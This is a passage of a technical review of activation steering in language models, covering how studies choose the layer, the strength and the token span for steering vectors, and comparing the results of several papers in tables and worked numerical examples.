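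The middle step of their model uses a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so whether an edit is stronger before or after a layer can depend on the input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3 and then applies the ReLU, and the edit adds 2. An input of 1 normally gives 3. Adding 2 before the layer gives 9, while adding it afterwards gives only 5, so the earlier edit is stronger. An input of −3 normally gives 0. Adding 2 before the layer still gives 0, because the ReLU still receives a negative number, while adding it afterwards gives 2, so only the later edit has an effect.

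Gadgil and colleagues used 13 of Tan and colleagues' multiple-choice datasets, with the same two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and the same slope-based measure of steerability. Their baseline was the layer with the highest average steerability for each behaviour. Choosing the best layer separately for every input raised average steerability above this baseline by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The best layer for an input was on average 3.8 layers away from the baseline layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

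The 55% and 86% are upper bounds, because finding the best layer for an input requires steering at every layer and knowing the intended answer, and a user who knew the answer would seldom need to steer. Some of the gain may also come from quirks of individual questions that can't be predicted from the prompt.

A usable method has to predict the best layer from the prompt alone. Gadgil and colleagues embedded each prompt with a separate model and trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from the embedding. The table shows the results on new questions for steering vectors from contrastive activation addition.

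| Model | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Inputs moved the right way, fixed | Inputs moved the right way, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.26 | 1.50 | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 1.49 | 1.68 | 83% | 85% |

The gains were 19% in Llama, roughly a third of the upper bound, and 12% in Qwen, roughly a seventh. The network often failed to pick the best layer, but the second or third best could still beat the fixed layer. The advantage held when added instructions encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and in the larger Qwen3 32B.

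The results for longer answers are weaker. Gadgil and colleagues measured how steering changed the probability of good answers relative to bad ones in a truthfulness dataset and a safety dataset. For safety in Llama, using the predicted layer raised average steerability from −0.05 to 0.86, but the share of inputs that moved towards the safer answer rose only from 48% to 56%. Their table gives identical truthfulness averages for Llama and Qwen, which looks like a copying error.

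### Predicting a good layer from the examples

Testing every layer and strength takes little compute when each test measures a single probability, but much more when a model has to write and grade hundreds of answers for each combination. Robertson et al. and Nguyen et al. both try to avoid this computation by looking at the examples used to build the vector, but their selection criteria are nearly opposite.

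Robertson and colleagues prefer layers where the differences between contrasting examples point in similar directions. For each contrasting pair, they compute the difference between the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. A layer's alignment is the average cosine over all pairs of these differences. For the cheerful and gloomy sentences, with differences (3, 1), (4, −2) and (2, 4), the three cosines are 0.71, 0.71 and 0, so the alignment is 0.47. The researchers compute their steering vectors from the answer tokens instead, because those vectors steer better.

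They rank the layers by alignment and then search only the top 15. These included the best layer they had found in 75% of the 60 combinations of model and concept. Fifteen random layers would include it about a third of the time, averaged over the three models, so alignment helps find the best layer. In the smallest model, though, 15 layers is more than half of the network. Searching only the top 15 cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2 and hardly changed the final score.

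The shortlist noticeably hurt results in 8 of the 60 cases, by nearly 11 points in the worst. One failure involved a Golden Gate Bridge vector in Gemma 2 2B. The vector worked best at layers 24 and 25, but alignment at the end of the prompt peaked much earlier. Robertson and colleagues found that in such cases, the alignment of the prompt states and that of the answer states rise and fall at different layers. This warning sign can be checked without steering. If the correlation between the two is below 0.2, they search the top 15 layers from both lists. This raised the share of cases where the list contained the best layer to 83% and halved the number of failures.

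Nguyen and colleagues prefer layers where the differences are spread out. They put every coordinate on a common scale, then treat each pair's difference as a point and measure the shortest network of straight lines that connects all the points. On the toy differences, without the rescaling, this network has two lines of length 3.16, for a total of 6.3. Adding the same vector to all three points would not change the total. The score therefore does not depend on the average difference, which is the steering vector, and measures only how much the examples vary around it.

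Suppose all three differences in a second layer are (3, 1), so that its alignment is 1 and its network has length 0. Robertson and colleagues would choose this layer, and Nguyen and colleagues would choose the first. Braun and colleagues' results support choosing for agreement, since steering worked better with datasets whose examples agreed. Why variation should help is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues show mathematically that the spread score differs from measures of separation, but not that it must find better layers.

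The experiments give the spread score some support. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with LayerNavigator, an earlier method that favours separation and agreement, and with a random layer from the middle third of the model. A second version of the score first rescales every difference to length 1, so only directions count. The figures are average probabilities of the intended answer for six behaviours, with one layer steered.

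| Model | Unsteered | Random middle layer | LayerNavigator | Spread | Spread, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

When the tests with two and three layers are included, the unit-length version beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 settings and tied in one. The original version won seven, tied one and lost seven. This fits poorly with the paper's argument that earlier methods go wrong by ignoring the lengths of the differences, because the version that discards those lengths did better. These tests compare selection rules with each other, so they don't show how often either version finds the best layer, as the 75% figure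 does for alignment.

The largest gains came from Qwen2.5 3B, where the unit-length version selected the last layer for all six behaviours. This selection therefore depended little on the behaviour, and an edit at the last layer may only adjust the balance between "Yes" and "No". In the two larger Qwen models, a random middle layer worked about as well as any method.

Alignment has the better evidence for written answers, because Robertson and colleagues graded text that the models wrote, while the main results for the spread score concern the probabilities of single words. It works as a way to shorten a search and not as a replacement for one. For yes-or-no tests there may be little to save. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a method that steers at every layer on 200 validation questions per behaviour and learns which layers suit each input. For all six behaviours together it took 15.9 minutes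 on average, compared with 8.4 for the spread score, and it reached 81.3% against 78.9%. (The unit-length version, which they left out of this comparison, averages 81.5% over the same settings, mostly thanks to Qwen2.5 3B.)

### One layer or several

If one good layer helps, steering at several might help more, but the edits are not independent. A layer adds its output to the stream, so the difference of means after the next layer is

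v₁₄ = v₁₃ + (difference in the average output of layer 14)

Adding v₁₃ at layer 13 and v₁₄ at layer 14 adds v₁₃ twice, because v₁₄ already includes it. With strength 1, the first edit moves the average gloomy state onto the average cheerful one. If layer 14 then responds as it does to real cheerful text, its output already matches the cheerful average, and the second edit overshoots by the full length of v₁₄. Adding the vector (3, 1) at each of three successive layers would give a total push of (9, 3).

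Nguyen and colleagues used a strength of 1 for each layer, regardless of how many layers they steered. These are their results for layers chosen with the unit-length score.

| Model | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 72.8% | 81.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.7% | 87.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.8% | 77.6% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.7% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2% | 83.7% | 83.6% |

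Steering a second layer improved both Llama models, and adding a third made them worse, much as repeatedly raising the strength at one layer might. Steering more layers also increased the side effects. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5 32B, perplexity rose from 3.5 to 4.3 with one layer, 6.3 with two and 10.0 with three, while the probability of the conscientious answer stayed at about 95%.

In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 3B, steering at layer 23 alone raised the probability of the conscientious answer from 69% to 74%. Adding layer 22 lowered it to 62%, and adding layer 21 as well lowered it to 52%, about chance. Repeated steering may not be the only cause, since steering at layer 21 alone was also harmful.

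Recomputing the vectors after each edit does little to solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues did this by running both sets of examples through the already steered model before choosing the next layer. The first edit shifts both sets by the same amount, so the difference between their means stays the same except where later layers respond unevenly, and the second vector still contains most of the first. Consistent with this, recomputing usually changed the results by less than a point, and lowered them more often than it raised them.

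Gadgil and colleagues report that contrastive activation addition works better on multiple-choice questions when applied at two layers instead of one, and that two or three layers generally work better than one on longer answers. Part of this gain is expected, because steerability is the effect per unit of strength, and two edits at the same strength have a larger combined effect than one. But the share of inputs that moved in the right direction also rose, and for small edits, more strength in the same direction would not change that share. Different layers may therefore steer different inputs. A fair test would compare one layer with several at the same total strength, divided among the layers. Steering everywhere has less support, since Li and colleagues got worse results when they edited every attention head.

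Removing a direction at several layers doesn't accumulate the way adding it does, because each later removal only takes out what the layers in between have written back. Arditi and colleagues accordingly removed the refusal direction at every layer but added it at only one.

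## Choosing the strength

After choosing the layer, the next step is to choose the steering strength, α. Raising α does not simply produce more of the behaviour. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the effects of changing α in a model simple enough to solve exactly, then looked for the same patterns in eleven real models. Their theory explains much of why steering works at one strength and fails at another, but it doesn't give the right strength in advance.

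### A model simple enough to solve

In the simplified model, every token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context (the text so far) contains tokens from a single concept. The probability of the next token depends only on the context's concept, and each token is most likely after contexts of its own concept. The model has one hidden state per context and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get the logits. It has no layers above the edit and no normalisation, and it has learned its training data's probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is the mean hidden state of some contexts that belong to the target concept minus the mean hidden state of an equal number that don't.

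Real text mixes concepts, and few abstract concepts match a fixed list of words, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge. In exchange, the assumptions reduce steering to a single rule. Logits depend linearly on the hidden state here, so adding αv raises the logit of each token z by α times a fixed number M(z), apart from a constant that all tokens share:

M(z) = average log p(z) after target contexts − average log p(z) after the other contexts

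They call this number the token's log-odds. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for the rest. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

In a simple example of steering towards joy, the text so far is "My day was" and only four words can follow: "awful" (probability 0.70, log-odds −1), "long" (0.20, 0), "pleasant" (0.09, 1) and "joyful" (0.01, 2). A log-odds of 2 means that "joyful" is typically e², or about 7.4, times as likely after joyful contexts as after other contexts.

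| Strength | "awful" | "long" | "pleasant" | "joyful" | "pleasant" or "joyful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

"Pleasant" belongs to the target concept, yet its probability rises and then falls. According to the formula, a token's probability rises with α only while its log-odds exceed the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average starts at −0.59 and climbs as probability moves to words with higher log-odds. The probability of "pleasant" peaks at an α of about 1.9, when the average reaches its log-odds of 1. "Long" is unrelated to joy, but its log-odds of 0 are above the average at first, so its probability rises as that of "awful" falls, until α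 reaches about 0.8. "Joyful" is the only word whose probability rises throughout, and only that of "awful" falls throughout.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. Every token except those with the highest or lowest log-odds has a single peak, and tokens of the target concept peak at larger strengths than all other tokens. The peaks also occur at different strengths in different contexts, which supports letting the strength vary with the input.

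The target concept as a whole behaves more simply. The last column of the table rises along an S-curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near 1. An unrelated concept eventually fades to nothing, as "long" does. (The paper's text describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives a probability of zero.)

In this example, the useful range for a reader is around α = 2, where the model usually picks one of two cheerful words. Raising α from 3 to 4 makes the concept barely more frequent and mostly adds repetition, because nearly all of the concept's probability is then on one word.

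Grammar also gets worse, because a token's log-odds are the same in every context. Suppose that after "I drank a cup", the model gives "of" a probability of 0.9999 and "joyful" 0.0001. If their log-odds are 0 and 2, the chance of "I drank a cup joyful" is 0.5% at α = 2, 23% at α = 4 and 94% at α = 6. A sentence has many places where only one word fits, so a strength that looks safe at each one can still spoil a long answer. A small increase in α is enough to turn rare errors into constant ones.

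### The cost of a small edit

Cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts a body of text. In the simplified model, a small edit raises it in proportion to α². For a single context the increase is approximately

½ Var(M) α²

where Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds under the unsteered probabilities. In the example this variance is 0.48. Cross-entropy therefore rises by about 0.0025 at α = 0.1 and by about 0.010 at α = 0.2, four times as much. Meanwhile the probability of a joyful word goes from 0.100 to 0.118 and then 0.139, so doubling the strength roughly doubles the intended change. Small edits give the most behaviour for the damage they do.

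The change in cross-entropy has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its training data, so steering in either direction can only raise it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This is true when performance is measured by cross-entropy, but some of the increase comes from the change the user asked for. A model steered towards joy will predict gloomy text less well even if everything it writes is fluent.

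### Why the prompt stops mattering

When the steering strength is far from zero, real transformers differ from the simplified model because of their final normalisation. In the simplified model, the favourite token's lead over the others grows without limit, and the cross-entropy grows with it.

Suppose two prompts produce the hidden states (3, 4) and (−1, 4). Adding the steering vector (1, 0) at strength 1,000 gives (1003, 4) and (999, 4). Rescaled to length 1, both are about (1.000, 0.004), so the unembedding matrix receives nearly the same input for both prompts. The sums still contain the original hidden states, but normalisation shrinks them along with the much larger steering vector.

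The layers above the edit can't restore the difference because they also normalise their input, so the sum of their outputs (R(α) in the earlier formula) stays bounded while αv keeps growing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α grows, the logits approach the unembedding of the normalised steering vector alone. In this limit, the model has the same next-token probabilities for every prompt. Cross-entropy levels off because the logits converge.

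Comparing the steered model's next-token probabilities on two unrelated prompts is a quick way to recognise a strength that is far too large. If the probabilities nearly match, the output depends on little besides the steering vector.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested models ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, including several sizes of GPT-2 and Gemma 3. They steered the models towards 12 concepts, such as joy, evil, lying, mathematics and coding. For each vector, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts expressing the concept. The 500 contrasting texts either expressed the opposite concept or were written by the model to be steered, starting from an empty prompt.

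The plots show, for each model and concept, how the probabilities of the eight most probable tokens at α = 200 change with strength. In the middle and late layers, most of these probabilities rose and then fell as predicted, while a few kept rising. Most of the tokens were related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. Early layers fitted less well, because the tokens often had nothing to do with the concept. The plots are good evidence that the pattern occurs, but they can't show that most of the vocabulary follows it, because they cover only eight tokens chosen for their high probability at an extreme strength.

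The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate. These were the tokens with the highest or lowest log-odds when the edit was at the last layer, but generally not when it was at an earlier one. One would expect this if the layers above the edit, which the simplified model lacks, change which tokens the vector favours. The shape of the curves can carry over to real models even when the log-odds do not identify the dominant tokens.

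Cross-entropy matched the theory best. On a million tokens of web text, it rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths in all the models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell as the strength of an "evil" vector increased.

The S-curve was the least reliable prediction, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe it as "more often true than false". They sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and less consistent for Llama 2 than for other models. At some layers and strengths, the most probable token was a hyphen or a full stop, so the output became punctuation and the concept disappeared.

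Some of the irregularity came from the judge. When the team steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the concept appeared to rise early, fall back and rise again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt with examples of what not to count removed most of that rise.

Sampling can also miss a change that has already begun. In the "cup" example, the probability of "joyful" rises 54-fold between α = 0 and α = 2, but the word would probably not appear in a few dozen samples at either strength. Someone who judges by samples alone may see no effect, double α and ruin the text.

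### Why judged behaviour rises and then falls

Bas and Novak varied the coefficient α from 1 to 20 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Trait scores for whole answers rose at first, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, whereas in the theory the target concept only becomes more probable as α grows. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout the range, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, kept improving with stronger steering.

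The difference probably comes from how each study scored its outputs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instructed their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so "Joyful joyful laughter joyful" would pass. Bas and Novak's judge followed a separate rubric for each trait, and a string of cheerful words is a poor display of extraversion. A high trait score requires both words from the concept and the ordinary words that make up an answer. As α rises, steering makes the concept words more likely and the ordinary words less likely, so the trait score peaks at an intermediate strength.

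If this explanation is right, the two curves are compatible, and formatting traits are the exception because broken text can still contain double spaces. Scoring the same outputs by both standards would test this directly, but no one has done so yet. When outputs degenerated into punctuation, even the lenient measure fell, which suggests another cause in those cases.

Bas and Novak also varied the number of contrasting examples used to build each vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from small sets did best at low coefficients, while those from larger sets kept improving at higher coefficients and lost quality later. They recommend collecting more examples, arguing that averaging removes noise. Vector size may also contribute to the pattern, because in their measurements the difference between the groups shrank as the sets grew, so the same coefficient added less unless the vectors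 were rescaled.

A made-up example shows the two effects. Suppose the true difference between the groups has length 3, and each pair of examples adds noise of length 10 in a random direction at right angles to it. Averaging 10 pairs leaves noise of length 3.2, slightly more than the true difference, and gives a vector of total length 4.4. Averaging 100 pairs leaves noise of length 1 and gives a total length of 3.2. The vector from the larger set is cleaner, but it is also about a quarter shorter, so part of its apparent tolerance for high coefficients arises because the same coefficient adds a shorter vector. Comparing the vectors at equal relative strength would separate the two effects.

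### One vector that steers for four tasks

Changing α can change which behaviour a vector produces, although people who tune it usually assume that it controls only how much of one behaviour they get. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector to steer a language model for four different tasks when added at four different lengths. One of the tasks was writing responses with negative sentiment. Each length produced its own task and none of the other three.

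In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model well for its own task. Adding both at once steered the model for a third task unrelated to either.

The experiments test two ideas that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described in 2024 as parts of the linear representation hypothesis. These are that a vector's length along a concept's direction represents the concept's intensity, and that the sum of two concepts' vectors represents having both. Hewitt takes the results as evidence that networks process directions in a highly nonlinear way, and advises people working on interpretability and safety to rely on strong evaluations of each intervention instead of on the hypothesis.

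Part of the effect doesn't require nonlinear processing in the layers above the edit. In the four-word example, where the logits change in exact proportion to α, the most probable word is "awful" at strength 0, "pleasant" at 2 and "joyful" at 4. Adding two vectors can also produce a word that neither produces alone. Suppose one vector raises the logits of three words, A, B and C, by 50, 0 and 40, and another raises them by 0, 50 and 40. The first makes A nearly certain and the second makes B nearly certain, but together they raise the logits by 50, 50 and 80, so the model picks C. Switching reliably between whole tasks over many prompts is a much stronger effect than switching between single words. Hewitt may well be right that it takes nonlinear processing, but a change of behaviour with strength doesn't prove that.

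Hewitt sees no reason to call differences of means or autoencoder features more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent. Critics can object that gradient descent may find vectors no model would ever produce while reading text, but he answers that an average of hidden states in a space with thousands of dimensions is also a strange object. He adds that trained vectors steer better, with less loss of quality and fewer unwanted effects. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples, though he allows that such a definition may exist.

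The point about performance is weaker than the rest of the reply, because a vector trained for its effect on the output should produce that effect well whether or not the model uses the direction in ordinary text. At strength 1, a difference of means connects the average activations of two real groups of texts, which an arbitrary trained vector does not. That is only a modest guarantee, and it no longer holds at strength 5.

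Independent evidence gives Hewitt some support. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested vectors from four steering methods on 950 concepts at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. If a vector represents its concept, decomposing it with a sparse autoencoder should bring up the matching feature. That feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance. The autoencoder's features could be at fault as easily as the vectors, but the result does not support the assumption that a vector that steers successfully must be the concept's own direction.

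None of this shows that an ordinary sentiment or refusal vector turns into a vector for something else at a different strength. Hewitt used training to search for a vector with that property, so we can't infer from it how often the property arises by accident. He also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Still, success with a difference-of-means vector at one strength is not evidence about how it behaves at another, so each strength that someone intends to use needs its own test.

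### Searching layers and strengths together

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest narrowing the search by finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then looking below it for the strength that brings out the concept most while keeping quality loss within a set limit. *How Far Can You Steer?* gives a detailed procedure of this kind that also chooses the layer. The paper used contrastive activation addition on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination.

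The search begins with a coarse scan, which first rescales each vector to the average length of the seven behaviours' vectors at that layer. At every layer, the scan adds the vector at strengths −1 and 1 and measures the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour at each strength. The layer with the largest gap between these two averages becomes the centre of a nine-layer window.

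Within the window, the search tries strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For each layer, it sums the best increase from a positive strength and the best decrease from a negative one, then keeps the layer with the highest total. In a 32-layer model, the scan and the window together require 118 combinations of layer and strength, compared with 256 for the full grid.

The search measures damage only after choosing a layer. It tests the model at each strength on MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. A strength is acceptable if the 95% lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stays above the limit on all three tests. The search picks the acceptable strength with the largest effect in the desired direction, or zero if no other strength qualifies, and then checks it on new questions without further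 tuning.

The paper uses "frontier" to mean the best effect available at each limit. Each limit has 56 cases, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviours and two directions. A setting passed the final check if it changed the behaviour in the intended direction on new questions and stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions.

| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that passed the final check | Share of usable cases |
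|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Loosening the limit from 1 point to 3 made far more settings usable, but loosening it further to 5 added few. Unusable settings usually still changed the behaviour but exceeded the limit. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit. The average effect across all the chosen settings was practically the same on new questions as on those used for selection.

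The low pass rate at 1 point partly reflects the size of the benchmarks. If steering changes the outcome on 4% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, there is no net loss, but the lower confidence bound is still about −1 point. Testing a 1-point limit therefore needs more questions. The selection rule adds to the problem because it favours strong edits that only just passed, some of them by luck. Someone who must stay within 3 points would be wise to select with a stricter limit.

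The chosen layers were 11 to 13 in Llama 2 7B, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B, 13 to 15 in Mistral 7B, and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has only 28 layers. At the 3-point limit, 12 of 14 settings passed in Qwen but only 8 of 14 in Mistral. Averaged over all limits, Qwen's settings had about half the effect of Mistral's (0.081 against 0.163), so its better pass rate may come from weaker steering.

The procedure fixes the layer before it measures any damage, so it can miss the layer that works best within the damage limit. For example, layer 13 might raise a behaviour by 20 percentage points, but by only 5 within the limit, while layer 15 might raise it by 15, and by 12 within the limit. The procedure would pick layer 13 and get only the 5-point increase. Measuring damage at every layer would avoid this, but with eight strengths and about 4,400 questions for each, a 32-layer model would have to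 answer over a million questions. Testing the best two or three layers from the window is a reasonable compromise, at roughly 35,000 answers per layer.

A limit also protects only the abilities it covers. At the 3-point limit, the chosen settings lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by an average of 10 percentage points. The test had only 64 questions, too few to establish a loss in most individual cases, but the average is strong evidence of one.

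The search used the probabilities of two supplied answers, and the effects of the same settings did not always carry over to answers the models wrote themselves. A language model rated these written answers from 0 to 4 for the behaviour, without being told which came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
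| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered refusal in written answers, and steering against hallucination increased hallucination. For Llama 3.1, 12 sets of answers were excluded because at least one answer never ended, a failure that can't be detected in a test where the model only picks between two options.

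A search on printed options is therefore best used to produce a shortlist of four or five strengths at the most promising layers, which is short enough to generate and grade complete answers for every combination. The shortlist should include strengths below the apparent best one, because an edit that is harmless over a single token may do damage over several hundred.

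## Choosing which tokens to edit and for how long

The same vector at the same strength can change one hidden state or several hundred, depending on how many tokens are edited. Turner and colleagues edited two tokens of the prompt, Panickssery and colleagues edited every token after the prompt, and Arditi and colleagues edited every token of both the prompt and the answer. Editing throughout the answer is now the usual practice, though few of the researchers who do it have tested whether so many edits are necessary. Recent experiments found that most of the edits are unnecessary for some behaviours.

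### How an edit reaches later tokens

At each step of a continuously steered answer, the next word can depend on the edit to the newest token, the cached keys and values of earlier edited tokens, and the words already written.

Any of these could make small errors grow over a long answer. Repeating the edit adds a chance of error at every step. If the edit causes a bad token once in 1,000 steps, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one. But repetition alone doesn't make an error more likely at step 500 than at step 5.

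The cache could make later errors more likely as edited tokens accumulate in it. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the values it reads, so the effect depends on the share of attention that goes to edited tokens. With an unedited prompt of 100 tokens and evenly spread attention, that share is 9% after 10 edited tokens and 75% after 300. The effect is limited because the share cannot exceed 100% and because the cache passes information only upwards through the layers. A token's hidden state at layer 20 can affect later tokens only above layer 20, so an edit's influence can pass from token to token only until it reaches the last layer.

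Each token the model generates is fed back through every layer and influences the next token, and this continues until the answer ends. A remark about cooking therefore makes another more likely, even after the edit is switched off.

Errors could plausibly compound under continuous steering, but this is a hypothesis, and each of the three routes (the direct effect of the edit, the cache, and the generated text) needs its own test. Stopping the edit early removes the direct effect but leaves the other two. Running identical text through the model with and without the edits shows what the cache contributes. Giving steered text to an unsteered model isolates the effect of the text.

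### Stopping after one token

Zhu and Zhu tested how much of the effect remains if the edits stop almost immediately. Their method, Prefix Steering, edits either the last token of the prompt alone or that token and the first few tokens of the answer. They compared spans of one and five tokens with full steering, which starts at the same token and continues to the end of the answer.

The experiments used four models: Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. Three of the five tasks required the whole answer to be safe, positive or polite. The other two required the last line of a solution to a mathematics problem to give the answer either in a box, using a typesetting command, or in plain text. Each steering vector was a difference of means, computed from 100 positive and 100 negative texts for each of the first three tasks, and from 50 problems with and without the formatting instruction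 for the other two.

Zhu and Zhu measured side effects by accuracy on the mathematics problems for the formatting tasks and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the other tasks. They tried nine layers and relative strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. On 50 tuning examples, they picked the layer and strength that produced the most of the target behaviour while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy. They repeated the experiments with COAST in place of addition.

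Editing one or five tokens often kept much of full steering's effect on behaviour and preserved more accuracy, although full steering still had the strongest effect in some cases. In OLMo 3 7B, extending the edits beyond a short prefix increased refusal only slightly, while accuracy kept falling. A higher strength partly made up for a short span. With full steering, a higher strength added little safety and greatly reduced accuracy.

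Refusal is a favourable case for a brief edit. In one example, a user asks how to synthesise a powerful opioid. After an edit to the last prompt token alone, the model begins with "Sorry" and continues to refuse. That first word might account for the rest of the refusal. The formatting results are harder to explain this way, because the model writes its reasoning before the formatted line, in solutions of up to 4,096 tokens. Either the edited token's cached state or the wording of the reasoning might carry the effect that far. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

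The comparison with full steering has two weaknesses. The accuracy limit is loose, since a model that scores 60% without steering could drop to 48% and still qualify. The strengths tested were also ten times apart. If 0.1 is too weak for full steering and 1 is too strong, 0.3 might have worked well, but it was not tested. A coarse search can also hurt the results of steering only a short prefix, but a slightly excessive strength does more harm when applied to hundreds of tokens. The results therefore show that brief edits are competitive with full steering, but they are weaker evidence that brief edits beat well-tuned full steering.

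Steering did better than a written instruction on safety and plain-text answers, while prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

They also tried other schedules on OLMo 3 7B, including strengths that fall gradually and two methods that compute the strength at each step. Several of these had a stronger effect on behaviour in some settings, but none consistently improved both behaviour and accuracy. The strength in the exponential schedule fell slowly, taking 128 tokens to reach 37% of its starting value. Over a 512-token answer, this schedule adds as much in total as 126 edits at the starting strength, so its results are weak evidence about schedules that fade within a few tokens.

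### How one edit can stand in for many

An instruction at the end of a prompt influences the answer because later tokens attend to it. Zhu and Zhu show that, under certain conditions, editing an existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head.

For example, an attention head whose values are single numbers might read some tokens with a combined weight of 2 and a value of 0, and the last prompt token with a weight of 1 and a value of 1. Its output is then 1/3. Adding an instruction token with a weight of 1 and a value of 5 raises the output to 6/4, or 1.5. An edit can produce the same output without the instruction by giving the last prompt token a weight of 2 and a value of 3, which are the combined weight and average value of the two tokens. The proof requires that some change to the hidden state can alter how much attention the token draws without altering its value.

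This match holds for one later token, whose query determines the weights. For another token, the same edit matches exactly only if the new query differs from the old one in directions that don't affect the relevant weights. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to how far the new query is from meeting that condition. Lengthening the instruction or editing more tokens adds conditions, and both tended to increase the error in OLMo 3 7B. Editing more tokens therefore does not necessarily make steering a better substitute for a prompt.

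A similar calculation shows how one strong edit can replace many weak ones. If several tokens receive an edit of strength λ, each shifts the head's average by an amount proportional to λ times its attention weight. To get the same shift from token j alone, the strength must be

β = λ (a₁ + a₂ + …) / a_j

where the sum covers the weights of all the tokens in the weaker intervention. Ten edits of strength 0.1 to tokens with equal weights are equivalent to one edit of strength 1. If token j draws half of the combined weight, a strength of 0.2 is enough. Zhu and Zhu compared 128 edits of strength 0.1 with a single edit in OLMo 3 7B, and of the strengths they tried, the one from this formula matched the head's output best.

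This analysis assumes that the hidden states before the edit are the same in both cases, but during real generation the edits also change the later layers and the words that follow. The formula is exact only if the edits do not change the attention weights, and different heads may need incompatible edits. It also omits normalisation. With 128 equally weighted tokens, β would be 12.8, and after normalisation an edit that large has almost the same effect as one of 100. A single edit that perfectly reproduces full steering might also reproduce its damage, so the strengths used in the behavioural experiments were chosen by testing.

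Those experiments also used differences of means instead of the vectors that the proof constructs. The paper's main text describes the two kinds of vector as "highly correlated", but its appendix reports only "partial directional alignment". The proof makes it plausible that a brief edit works like a prompt, but the evidence that it does comes from the behavioural results.

Zhu and Zhu cite work by Bao and colleagues (2026), who train steering vectors specifically for edits to only a few prompt tokens. Such training could favour vectors whose influence lasts through the cache, whereas taking a difference of means does not select for this.

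### What cached edits do to later tokens

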